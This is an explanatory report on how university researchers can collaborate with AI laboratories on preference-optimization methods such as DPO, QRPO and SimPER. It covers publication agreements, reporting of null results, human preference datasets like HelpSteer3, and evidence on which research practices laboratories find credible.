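A grant of API credit pays for sampling answers from a strong model or using it as a judge. If the provider's fine-tuning service accepts preference pairs, a group could also use credit to train the model on two datasets of equal size and see which one improves it more. The group usually couldn't test a new loss, because the provider runs its own training code and exposes only a few settings. Fine-tuning credit therefore suits studies of data better than studies of algorithms. The provider may also withdraw the model before anyone can repeat the experiment.

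Only the laboratory can test a new loss on its private models. Laboratories have done so without a formal agreement, as when Meta tried Stanford University's DPO for Llama 3 and Hugging Face tried APO for SmolLM3. Neither company reported the size of the gain, and outsiders can't tell whether the methods compared were tuned equally. With an agreement, the university could have asked for this information in advance.

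The laboratory can take part in such a test without handing over its data. The university can send code for laboratory staff to run, and they can return only the totals, much as in OpenAI's joint study of ChatGPT use.

Papers with both company and university authors sometimes use only public models, as the Meta and Yale study of judges and the Meta and Virginia Tech study of SFT did. This makes their results easier to check, and both papers include unwelcome findings about common practice. But they don't show what happens in Meta's own production recipe.

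### Human preference data from Nvidia

A company can also help without running experiments, by releasing data that a university couldn't afford to collect. The main recent example is HelpSteer, a series of datasets from Nvidia. The first paper, *HelpSteer* (2023), explains that the company paid people to label the data instead of using GPT-4 because the biases of GPT-4's labels were unclear and OpenAI's terms of use made it doubtful that anyone could release such labels as open data.

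Later releases added labels that allow new comparisons. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) contains the direction and strength of each preference, plus a written reason. Nvidia used these labels to compare reward models trained on preferences with ones trained on ratings, and then combined the two approaches. The combined model scored 94.1 on RewardBench.

The largest release is described by Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. It has 40,476 comparisons, labelled by more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions:

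| Part | Comparisons | Source of prompts | Company managing the labellers | Agreement (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | WildChat | Scale AI | 0.896 |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | WildChat | Scale AI | 0.894 |
| Code | 8,857 | ShareGPT | Scale AI | 0.897 |
| 13 languages other than English | 8,063 | ShareGPT | Translated | 0.857 |

ShareGPT is a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share, so all the prompts come from real use. Three to five people labelled each comparison on a scale from −3 (first answer much better) to 3 (second answer much better). Nvidia kept the three labels closest to each other and rounded their average, but dropped the comparison if those three differed by more than 2. For example, if five people gave −3, 1, 1, 2 and 3, Nvidia would average 1, 1 and 2 and round the result to 1.

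The kappa values are much higher than those for people's votes on LMArena prompts, but the two sets aren't comparable, because Nvidia calculated its values after removing outliers and the comparisons with the most disagreement. It also used a weighted version of kappa, which counts small differences as partial agreement. A method that works well on these labels might do worse on raw ones.

The strength of the preferences also varies between parts of the dataset. Labellers for the three Scale AI parts often called one answer clearly better, while those for the multilingual part more often chose a weak preference or disagreed about which answer was better. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two companies may have trained their labellers differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. A method that gives strong preferences more weight could therefore seem to work worse in other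 languages for reasons unrelated to language.

Lambert estimates that each human judgment costs from $1 to more than $10, so three labels for each comparison would have cost from about $120,000 to more than $1.2 million. Specialists probably cost more, and the multilingual, science and code parts required annotators with language fluency, a relevant degree or work experience.

Nvidia also solved some legal problems that a university group might face. It signed a contract with the AI company Mistral that allowed it to release answers from two of Mistral's models under a permissive licence. To avoid publishing text by ChatGPT, it replaced ChatGPT's earlier turns in the conversations with turns by other models. A group that buys its own labels has to settle such legal questions before the work starts.

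Nvidia itself uses HelpSteer3, listing it in the post-training data of a 30-billion-parameter model released in August (Nvidia, 2026). A university study on HelpSteer3 is therefore closer to a laboratory's conditions than one on UltraFeedback, at least in its labels.

The answers are less suitable because they came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, which makes them off-policy for any current model. One solution is to train a reward model on most of the human comparisons, check it against the rest, and use it to label new answers from the model being trained. Wang and colleagues' own reward models, based on a 70-billion-parameter Llama, reached 82.4% on RM-Bench, about 10 points above earlier reward models. Nvidia used one of its own reward models in this way in the RLHF training of Nemotron 3 Nano, according to a copy of the reward model's card at FriendliAI. The card for a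 later version cites *HelpSteer3-Preference*.

Open data don't make every result repeatable. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports a headline score of 92.0% on RewardBench, but that score came from what the paper calls an internal base model, so the dataset alone wasn't enough to reproduce it.

### Public model projects

A public project can offer both a complete recipe and staff who are allowed to discuss it. The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. This family of open models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, came out in September 2025. Its preference stage uses QRPO, a method developed at EPFL, so the path from university research to a released model was short here too.

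DPO cancels the unknown prompt term in its derivation by comparing two answers. QRPO instead replaces each reward with its quantile, meaning the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher. Quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the unknown term becomes a known constant:

$$\beta\log Z = \beta\log\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du = \beta\log\left[\beta\left(e^{1/\beta}-1\right)\right]$$

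The method can then learn from single scored answers. Its adoption in Apertus doesn't show that it beats a well-tuned DPO.

Charles University in Prague coordinates OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of European universities, companies and computing centres building open models for Europe's languages. A project like this could test whether a preference method works across many languages. A group outside the consortium would probably need to partner with a member, and should ask early who decides what goes into the final training recipe.

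Researchers can also build on a public recipe without an agreement with the laboratory. Lambert describes Ai2's best work as research infrastructure, and recalls visiting a leading university where many graduate students were building on Olmo. Researchers who work this way don't get the team's advice or access to its internal tests, but the laboratory can't stop them from publishing.

### What to settle before the first run

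If the laboratory will run the method on private models, a written agreement should come before any results. These steps cover the main points:

1. Write down the question, the baseline, the tuning budget for each method and the main measure of success.
2. Choose the smallest gain that counts as useful.
3. Secure the university's right to publish any result, including a null result or an abandoned test.
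4. List the facts that the laboratory will disclose and those it can keep secret.
5. Set a deadline for the laboratory's review, such as 30 days, after which the university may publish.
6. Agree who owns the code, data and checkpoints, and who pays for the computing.
7. Run the same comparison on an open model, and release the code and data.

The agreement should define a null result. If the smallest useful gain is 2 points and the 95% interval runs from −1 to 1.5, the study has ruled out a useful gain. If the interval runs from −3 to 4, the study is inconclusive. Both results are worth publishing, but they have different implications for another laboratory. The laboratory should be able to remove the confidential facts on the list during its review, but it should not be able to remove the result.

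Without the right to publish null results, the published results would be misleading. Suppose a method's true gain is 1 point, the measured gain has a standard error of 1 point, and the partners publish only significant improvements. They would publish about 17% of the time, and the average published gain would be 2.5 points. Readers would think the method seems to work well in laboratories, and wouldn't know about the tests without a significant improvement.

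Laboratories often don't want to reveal benchmark scores, model sizes or data. They can still disclose enough to be useful:

- **Rank:** the new method came second of five.
- **Size class:** the model had between 10 and 100 billion parameters.
- **Standardised gain:** the difference between the methods, divided by the standard deviation between seeds.

The standardised gain allows readers to calculate the statistical significance without knowing the scores. With $n$ seeds per method, a gain $G$ and a standard deviation $s$:

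$$t = \frac{G}{s}\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}$$

If a method gains 1.2 points, the standard deviation is 0.6 and there are four seeds, the laboratory can report a gain of 2 standard deviations. This gives a $t$ of 2.83 and a p-value of about 0.03. The laboratory should also report whether the gain exceeded the threshold in step 2, because these figures don't show whether the gain matters in practice. A relative gain is less informative on its own, because 4% could mean a rise from 50 to 52 or from 25 to 26.

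The partners can also report how much of the method's gain on an open model remained on the private one. If the method gains 5 points on the open model and 2 on the private model, on the same benchmark, 40% of the gain remained. But if each gain has a standard error of 1 point, the 95% interval for that share runs from about zero to 80%. The partners should report the interval too, or readers may take 40% for a precise figure.

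### Checking the result and staying independent

Outsiders can't verify a result on a private model. A public replication only partly solves this problem. If the gain appears in both the laboratory and the replication, others can at least check the code and the public evidence. If it appears only in the laboratory, readers have to trust the partner's report, and the paper should say so. A researcher from a third institution could also watch the private runs and confirm that they followed the plan.

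The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 recipe is again a good choice for the replication. To study a trend across sizes, a group could apply its own SFT and preference training to Olmicro, a suite of five models that Ai2 released in November 2026. The models share an architecture and training recipe, and come with code, logs and checkpoints. They range from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, so even the largest is still small.

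Dependence on the partner is harder to deal with. The departures from Ai2 show how quickly a student can lose mentors and a host team. Dependence can also threaten independent judgment. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, describes economists and philosophers leaving universities for AI companies, where an entry-level research economist can earn nearly three times a typical professor's salary, and suggests that this may subtly change their incentives. A researcher who hopes for a job at the partner company may likewise hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses it.

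A university supervisor without financial ties to the company should have the final say over the paper. The group should keep a working copy of the code and enough of its own computing time to finish the public half alone. A thesis shouldn't depend on a chapter that the company could delay.

Joint work can also shift the research question towards a product's needs. A university might want to know whether a method makes answers more accurate, while a company might care more about thumbs-up ratings or return visits. Each partner can name one main measure, and they can agree to publish the results for both. If the method is trained on users' reactions, one of the measures should detect flattery or other ways of pleasing people without helping them.

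Product needs can improve a study too. Laboratory staff may notice that a method doubles the length of answers or makes the model more expensive to serve, problems that an academic benchmark can miss. The university only needs to make sure that these concerns add to its research question rather than replace it.

### A package that an engineer can test in a week

Much of the effort of arranging joint work is wasted if the method is hard to run. A university group should assume that one laboratory engineer will spend a week on the method, and prepare a package with a small code change, default settings, the expected gain and the known failures.

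**Code.** The change should work inside the laboratory's existing DPO code and be easy to switch off. For example, a term that rewards a high probability for the chosen answer, similar to the one Meta used, needs only two extra lines:

```python
loss = dpo_loss(chosen, rejected, beta)
if alpha > 0:
    loss = loss - alpha * chosen_logp / chosen_length
```

The code should reproduce the laboratory's old loss exactly when `alpha` is zero. The package should also contain a small numerical test. In the example from the first section, the chosen answer had a log-probability of −38 and the DPO loss was 0.474. If that answer has 20 tokens and `alpha` is 0.2, the new term adds 0.2 × 38/20 = 0.38, so the total should be 0.854. An engineer can check this in minutes, before using any GPU time.

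The group should supply default settings and a short list of alternatives, and explain which setting to change first, because good settings often don't carry over from one setup to another. It should also state how much memory and training time the method needs compared with DPO. If the package includes data, the engineer will need to know its licence and which models wrote or labelled the answers.

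The group should give the expected gain on each main benchmark as a range, with the model sizes and tuned baseline it is based on. A control helps the engineer see whether the method works for the claimed reason. On one slide, Geng and Lambert show that DPO on weak models' answers raised the Tülu 3 model's score on school mathematics from 76.0% to 81.5%, while the control, SFT on weak answers, lowered it to 70.3%. An engineer who saw the score rise with both methods would know that something differed from the original experiment.

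**Known failures.** Geng and Lambert's list of surprises in Olmo 3 suggests several checks that the group can run before handing over the method:

| Possible failure | Check |
|---|---|
| The model claims to be another company's assistant | Ask who made it in 100 different ways |
| Answers become longer | Compare average length with DPO on the same prompts |
| Hallucination scores improve, but people notice more false claims | Read 100 answers to factual questions |
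| The gain depends on the prompt mix | Retrain without each main subject area |
| The gain depends on the SFT model | Repeat the comparison from a second checkpoint |

The package should include the results, even bad ones. If the researchers report a problem and suggest a remedy, the engineer is less likely to stop the test than if he or she discovers the problem a few days in.

The engineer's work takes a week. On the first day, they add the code, run the numerical test and confirm that the old loss still works. Over the next two days, they try six settings for up to 30% of a full run. They then train the new method and the laboratory's tuned baseline with three new seeds each. They spend the last day comparing scores and reading answers. For an 8-billion-parameter model and about 60,000 pairs, the week's work would take roughly 170 GPU-hours at the rates used in the previous section, or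 just under a day on eight GPUs.

Such a test can only detect large gains. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, three seeds per method give an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 5.5 points. The laboratory has probably also used far more than six runs to tune its own baseline. The aim of the week is therefore to find out whether the method runs without trouble, moves the scores in the expected direction and deserves a larger test. If it doesn't, the engineer can send back the settings and training curves, and the university group might be able to tell from them whether the method failed or just needed a different learning rate.

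## Which practices laboratories treat as credible

The best guide to what evidence persuades a laboratory to try an outside method is a case in which a laboratory tested or used one and said why. Statements by staff about what persuades them are weaker evidence, because people don't always describe their own decisions accurately, and an outside observer's inference is weaker still. Most of the good evidence comes from open laboratories, since closed ones disclose little about how they use preferences.

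Even the good evidence is often indirect. For example, Meta evidently values on-policy data but might still be interested in a university study that used off-policy data.

### Outside methods in open models

*EXAONE 4.0* (2025) reports that the Korean company LG used a preference method called SimPER for its EXAONE 4.0 models. *Apertus* (2025) explains why the team that built the Swiss Apertus models chose QRPO.

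| Laboratory and model | Outside method | Test the laboratory describes | Result it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 (2024) | DPO | Comparison with reinforcement learning on large models | DPO better and cheaper, without figures |
| Hugging Face, SmolLM3 (2025) | APO | Internal comparison | APO better, without figures |
| LG, EXAONE 4.0 (2025) | SimPER | None where it introduces the method | – |
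| EPFL and ETH Zurich, Apertus (2025) | QRPO | Comparison with DPO at 8B and 70B | Similar at 8B, QRPO better at 70B |
| Ai2, Olmo 3 (2025) | Delta Learning | Comparison with other preference data, and a check after RLVR | Full benchmark scores |
| LLM-jp, LLM-jp-4 (2026) | DPO | Evaluation of the final models only | – |

**QRPO.** The Apertus team had objections to both of the usual approaches. Online reinforcement learning needs careful tuning and a lot of compute. DPO learns only which of two answers is better, and it can make both less probable. QRPO avoids the second problem by giving each answer its own target. Its loss for one answer is:

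$$\left(R_q - \beta'\log Z - \beta'\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2$$

Here $R_q$ is the answer's quantile among ten answers from the SFT model, and $\beta'$ is the penalty strength divided by the answer's length. In Apertus, $\beta'$ averaged about 0.03, which makes $\beta'\log Z$ about 0.895. The loss is then zero when the logarithm of the probability ratio equals $(R_q - 0.895)/0.03$. An answer that scores at least as high as all ten reference answers has a quantile of 1, so the target is to make it about 33 times as probable. For an answer with a quantile of 0.2, the target is to make it about ten billion times less probable. Making both answers less probable can reduce the DPO loss, but here it would miss the first target.

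The team trained with QRPO and DPO on the same pairs, built from the answers of five other open models and its own SFT model. The two methods performed similarly at 8 billion parameters, but QRPO did better at 70 billion, so the team adopted it. A university group that tested only the smaller model would have seen a tie and might have abandoned QRPO. However, the team summarizes the comparison in one sentence, and it is unclear how thoroughly DPO was tuned at the larger size.

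**SimPER.** Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SimPER*, proposed a loss with no reference model and no settings of its own:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPER}} = -\exp\left(\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\right) + \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right)$$

Each term in the loss is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to an answer's tokens. If this mean is 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, the loss is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. The gradient with respect to an answer's average log-probability has the same magnitude as this mean, so training pushes less against a rejected answer as it becomes improbable. Xiao and colleagues argue that this helps keep the chosen answer from becoming less probable too. The method still requires tuning the learning rate.

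The original study followed some of the practices recommended here. It covered five base models, two chat benchmarks and ten other benchmarks, and Xiao and colleagues released their code. They report a lead of up to 5.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, but that figure comes from the most favourable comparison.

LG used SimPER for a different purpose. Its reinforcement learning had improved reasoning but weakened other skills, so LG followed it with two stages of preference learning. The model generated 4 to 16 answers to each query, and LG used a combined score for correctness, preference, consistent language and brevity to select the chosen and rejected answers. The first stage was meant to shorten the model's reasoning without making it less accurate. LG does not explain why it picked SimPER "among various reference-free preference optimization methods".

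**Changes to reinforcement learning.** Laboratories also borrow from outside work on RLVR. For Olmo 3, Ai2 adopted two published changes to GRPO. It removed groups of answers that all earn the same reward, as in DAPO, and stopped dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, as in Dr. GRPO. Ai2 tried new algorithms on mathematics first, so those tests provide little evidence about chat.

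LG started from some of the same research but made a different choice. It dropped the groups in which every answer was correct but kept those in which every answer was wrong, citing work on learning from failures. LG writes that these wrong answers receive a small penalty, but under the formula in *EXAONE 4.0*, the advantages in every group add up to zero, so a group of equally wrong answers gets no penalty. Outsiders would need the code to find out what LG did. The two laboratories' opposite choices also show that adoption alone doesn't prove a result is right.

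### How DPO reached Llama 3

DPO is the strongest counterexample to the recommendations here, because it became standard even though the original study followed few of them. That study, which Rafailov and colleagues published in May 2023, used small models and included no later training stages.

In *Tülu 3*, his 2024 announcement of that recipe, Lambert recalls that no clearly influential model used DPO until the autumn of 2023, when several did, including Zephyr-Beta from Hugging Face and Tülu 2 from Ai2. According to Lambert, all of these breakthroughs depended on finding a lower learning rate. He adds that Christopher Manning, one of DPO's inventors, thanked him for "saving DPO".

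Tülu 2 also showed that DPO worked on a much larger model. In his farewell post in Interconnects, Lambert calls Tülu 2 the first public model to do DPO well at 70 billion parameters. Meta then used DPO in 2024 for Llama 3, which has up to 405 billion parameters. Tülu 2 may have helped persuade Meta, but this is an inference from the timing.

The lower learning rate may not be the whole explanation. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, Lambert credits the UltraFeedback dataset with starting what he calls the DPO revolution. The new data and the lower learning rate came into use at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Mahadik and colleagues found that the best learning rate for DPO varied between datasets, which suggests that the two effects may also have depended on each other.

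Later recipes use much lower learning rates for preference optimization than for SFT, so a team trying DPO early on could easily have picked a bad rate. For LLM-jp-4, Liu and colleagues used a peak rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 9 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO, 44 times lower. The Apertus team's rate for QRPO was 10 times lower than its SFT rate for the 8-billion-parameter model and 20 times lower for the 70-billion-parameter model. A laboratory that tried DPO in mid-2023 at close to its usual SFT rate would probably have concluded that the method didn't transfer.

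Poor tuning can therefore make a good method look useless or a useless one look good. Luckily for DPO, others kept searching for better settings. A group can rely less on luck by publishing the range of learning rates it tried at each model size, including those that failed.

Lambert worked on open post-training at Hugging Face and Ai2 during these months, so he knows the events well but isn't neutral. His account is still the most specific explanation of why a method that later became standard was hardly used at first.

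### Rival explanations for adoption

The best direct evidence at least partly supports simplicity as a practice that laboratories find credible. The Llama 3 team member who praised the simple training loop in Interconnects also said that it performed best in the team's tests and made the results reproducible. Simplicity could also explain the appeal of SimPER, which needs no reference model and no tuning of settings in the loss. QRPO can train on stored answers, and Delta Learning changes only the data.

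But laboratories accept complicated methods if they expect a large enough gain. LG and Ai2 both run large-scale reinforcement learning, which is much harder to operate than DPO. According to Lambert, the makers of GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro used newer forms of distillation in 2026, where a model learns from one or more teacher models. Using specialist models as teachers adds a stage but lets separate groups work in parallel, as Llama 3's simple loop also did. Large teams may therefore care more about whether a method is easy to organise than whether its formula is simple.

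A preference method could still be used in such a recipe, for example to train one of the teachers. A university group would then need to show that the benefit remains after distillation into the final model, which none of the original studies in the table tested.

**Released code.** *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (QRPO, 2025) came with unusually complete code. It runs on Hugging Face's widely used TRL library and includes the DPO, REBEL and SimPO baselines, the training and plotting scripts, and a description of the software environment. The researchers warn that few people have the hardware to reproduce their exact numbers, but an adopter can still check how they ran the baselines, which a written description rarely allows.

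Releasing code makes a method easier to test, but it is hard to show that this causes laboratories to adopt the method. If nine in ten papers on new preference methods release code, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that five adopted methods would all have code, even if laboratories ignored it. The same problem affects every explanation based only on successful cases. A better study would start from all the preference methods published in one year, record which practices each paper followed, and check two years later which methods laboratories had used.

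QRPO's first author, Matrenok, also worked on Apertus, according to the author list quoted in *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026). Delta Learning reached Olmo 3 through a similar personal link. These links may be why both methods were compared directly with the alternatives.

The role of a personal link is less clear for DPO. Lambert moved from Hugging Face to Ai2 in October 2023, shortly before Tülu 2 came out. He could have brought knowledge about the learning rate with him, but he describes his part in Tülu 2 mainly as helping Ai2 to release the model well. SimPER has no visible link to LG, since none of its authors lists LG as an affiliation. A personal link therefore seems to help, but a method can be adopted without one.

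A strong public model is a better explanation for the adoption of DPO than for that of SimPER or QRPO. SimPER appeared in February 2025, and LG had used it by July. QRPO appeared in July 2025, and the Apertus report followed in September. Other teams had little time to build an impressive model with either method first.

However, DPO had to overcome doubts that no longer exist. Lambert recalls that in 2023 many companies thought SFT was enough and doubted that they needed RLHF. Once DPO had succeeded, a laboratory with a working DPO pipeline could test a related loss at little risk. A method that requires a new kind of pipeline might again need a strong public model before laboratories adopt it.

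Meta's extra loss term, QRPO and SimPER also all address the same weakness of DPO, which is that training can make chosen answers less probable. Laboratories may be more willing to adopt a method that fixes a problem their staff have already seen in their runs than one that only promises a higher score. This is plausible but unproven, especially for LG, which doesn't say whether it had the problem.

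### What staff say about outside work

Laboratory staff explain what they chose more often than they say what would convince them. Liu and colleagues give the most explicit criteria. Besides the licensing rules described earlier, they restrict outside data, models and software to those that other people can obtain or rebuild from public information. These rules address reproducibility and law, but not how large a gain has to be or how many models a study should cover.

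Following the rules can take a lot of computation. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of web pages selected for educational value by a classifier trained on Llama 3's labels. LLM-jp wanted a similar collection for pretraining, but Llama's licence conflicted with LLM-jp's release policy. LLM-jp therefore had the open Qwen3-32B relabel 450,000 documents, trained a new classifier and ran it on all 24.5 billion documents in the underlying collection. Running the classifier alone occupied 128 H200 GPUs for about a day and a half, or roughly 4,600 GPU-hours. A preference dataset is far smaller, but a laboratory with the same rules would also have to relabel or leave out one that Llama had labelled.

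LLM-jp's tests of outside datasets for midtraining support checking a dataset's effect after later training stages as well. LLM-jp trained 16 models, including each of eight datasets in half of them, so that it could estimate each dataset's effect separately. It measured the effects before and after a round of SFT. On the four benchmarks it ran at both points, 11 of the 32 estimated effects changed sign. For example, a set of science and engineering questions from Nvidia had a very large positive effect on the Swallow benchmark before SFT and a slightly negative one afterwards. Many of the smaller changes could be noise, because there were only 16 models. LLM-jp kept seven of the datasets and dropped one that had reduced both programming scores after SFT.

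Apple has reported a similar experience, although it doesn't release the weights of its main models and is closer to a closed laboratory. According to Interconnects' summary of Apple's 2024 report on its foundation models, the best model after SFT didn't lead to the best model after RLHF. Apple therefore chose checkpoints partly by letting a reward model pick the best of several answers, to see how much reinforcement learning could still improve each checkpoint. Like the pass@64 measure, this test estimates a checkpoint's potential as well as its current average. It is the nearest thing to evidence from a closed laboratory that a score taken right after one training stage isn't enough.

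The Apertus team checked some of its model-generated labels against people. It tested several models and instructions on 800 human labels, then chose Qwen3-32B to sort prompts into controversial and uncontroversial ones. The chosen setup was right 73% of the time, while pairs of people agreed with each other 66% of the time. For controversial prompts, the same model scored answers by how well they followed a charter of 11 principles. In the team's survey of 163 Swiss residents, 97% of non-neutral responses agreed with the charter's principles. That supports the principles, but people who approve of a principle can still disagree with how a model applies it.

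Thomas Scialom, who led alignment for Llama 3, said in a 2024 podcast that he would spend his entire alignment budget on preference data and none on written example answers, because preferences cost less and generally led to better performance. Lambert concluded from that year's reports that small changes to the loss brought only marginal gains and that selecting and filtering data mattered most.

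If so, university groups would do better to study data than to propose another variant of DPO. Li found no significant winner among 19 variants, which supports this conclusion, as does the success of Delta Learning. But four of the five outside methods in the table above are loss functions, so laboratories still adopt new ones. Even a small gain may justify changing the loss function, because the change takes an engineer only a few hours.

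### Closed laboratories and human preference data

Outsiders know about preference training in closed laboratories mostly through observers' accounts. Lambert wrote in 2024 that these laboratories make extensive use of answers from their own models (on-policy data), both because such data had repeatedly proved effective and because other companies' terms of use restrict training on their models' outputs. Given those restrictions, a laboratory could use on-policy data even if off-policy data worked equally well, so the practice does not by itself show that on-policy data works better.

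OpenAI's account of the withdrawn GPT-4o update shows that the company gave live tests a lot of weight when deciding whether to release it. But that decision concerned OpenAI's own finished model, and the company may apply different standards when deciding which papers to follow up.

Human preference data are where academic and commercial practice appear to differ most. Lambert writes that academic studies find synthetic preferences about as good as human ones, but that frontier laboratories still treat human preference data as a "competitive moat". There are several ways to reconcile the two:

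- Academic comparisons often use a model as the final judge, which can hide the advantages of human labels.
- Human labels may matter mainly for the strongest models, whose mistakes are hard for another model to notice.
- Laboratories may want data that competitors can't copy, even if the benefit is small.
- The practice may be partly habit, left over from a time when models were poor judges.

The open models don't settle the question. Meta paid for human comparisons, while the Apertus and LLM-jp teams relied on open judges or reward models. In 2024, Nvidia replaced much of the human data for its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model with synthetic data. Lambert noted at the time that people didn't consider Nemotron as strong as Llama 3.1, but the two models also differed in many other ways.

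A university group can test whether its result depends on the source of the labels by relabelling a human-labelled dataset with a model. Using Gemma 4 31B to judge all of HelpSteer3's human-labelled comparisons, with each pair shown in both orders, would cost about $20. The group would then train the new method and DPO on each set of labels and compare the new method's lead over DPO. If the lead is 3 points with both sets, a laboratory with its own human data has less reason to dismiss the result. If the lead falls to zero with human labels, the method may only have been exploiting the judge's biases. The final evaluation should include human votes, because a model judge could favour the models trained on model labels.

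### How strong the evidence is for each practice

In the table below, "strong" means at least one laboratory acted on the practice and explained why. "Moderate" means staff have described it as useful, or laboratories follow it without giving a reason. "Weak" means the evidence is an inference, and "none" means the adoption cases and the statements above provide no evidence. The ratings measure what laboratories value, not how much a practice improves a study. Equal tuning is the clearest example, since the scientific case for it is strong but no adopter names it as a reason for trusting a paper.

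| Practice | Open laboratories | Closed laboratories | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the baseline the same tuning | Weak | None | DPO spread only after teams found a lower learning rate |
| Testing several model sizes | Strong, but only one case | None | The Apertus team chose QRPO after comparing it with DPO at 8B and 70B |
| Testing several datasets | None | None | Laboratories compare datasets for their own models, but no adopter cites a method's results across datasets |
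| Sampling comparisons from the model being trained | Strong | Weak | Ai2 tested such data for Tülu 3, and LG and LLM-jp use them; Lambert reports the same of closed laboratories |
| Using an open judge with a suitable licence | Strong | None | LLM-jp excludes data labelled by models with restrictive terms |
| Checking the judge against people | Moderate | None | The Apertus team compared its prompt classifier with 800 human labels |
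| Using human preference labels | Moderate | Weak | Scialom favoured spending on preferences; Lambert describes human data as a competitive asset |
| Testing on real users' prompts | Moderate | Weak | Ai2 and the Apertus team train on WildChat; OpenAI relies on live tests of its own models |
| Testing inside a complete recipe | Strong | Moderate | Ai2 rechecked DPO after RLVR, and LLM-jp tested datasets after SFT; Apple judges checkpoints partly by their potential for RLHF |
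| Working jointly with a laboratory | Moderate | None | Researchers behind QRPO and Delta Learning were on the adopting teams |
| Making the method simple to run | Strong | None | A Llama 3 team member named the simple, reproducible loop as a reason for using DPO |
| Releasing complete code | Moderate | None | LLM-jp requires open software; for QRPO and SimPER, code was available but may not have been decisive |
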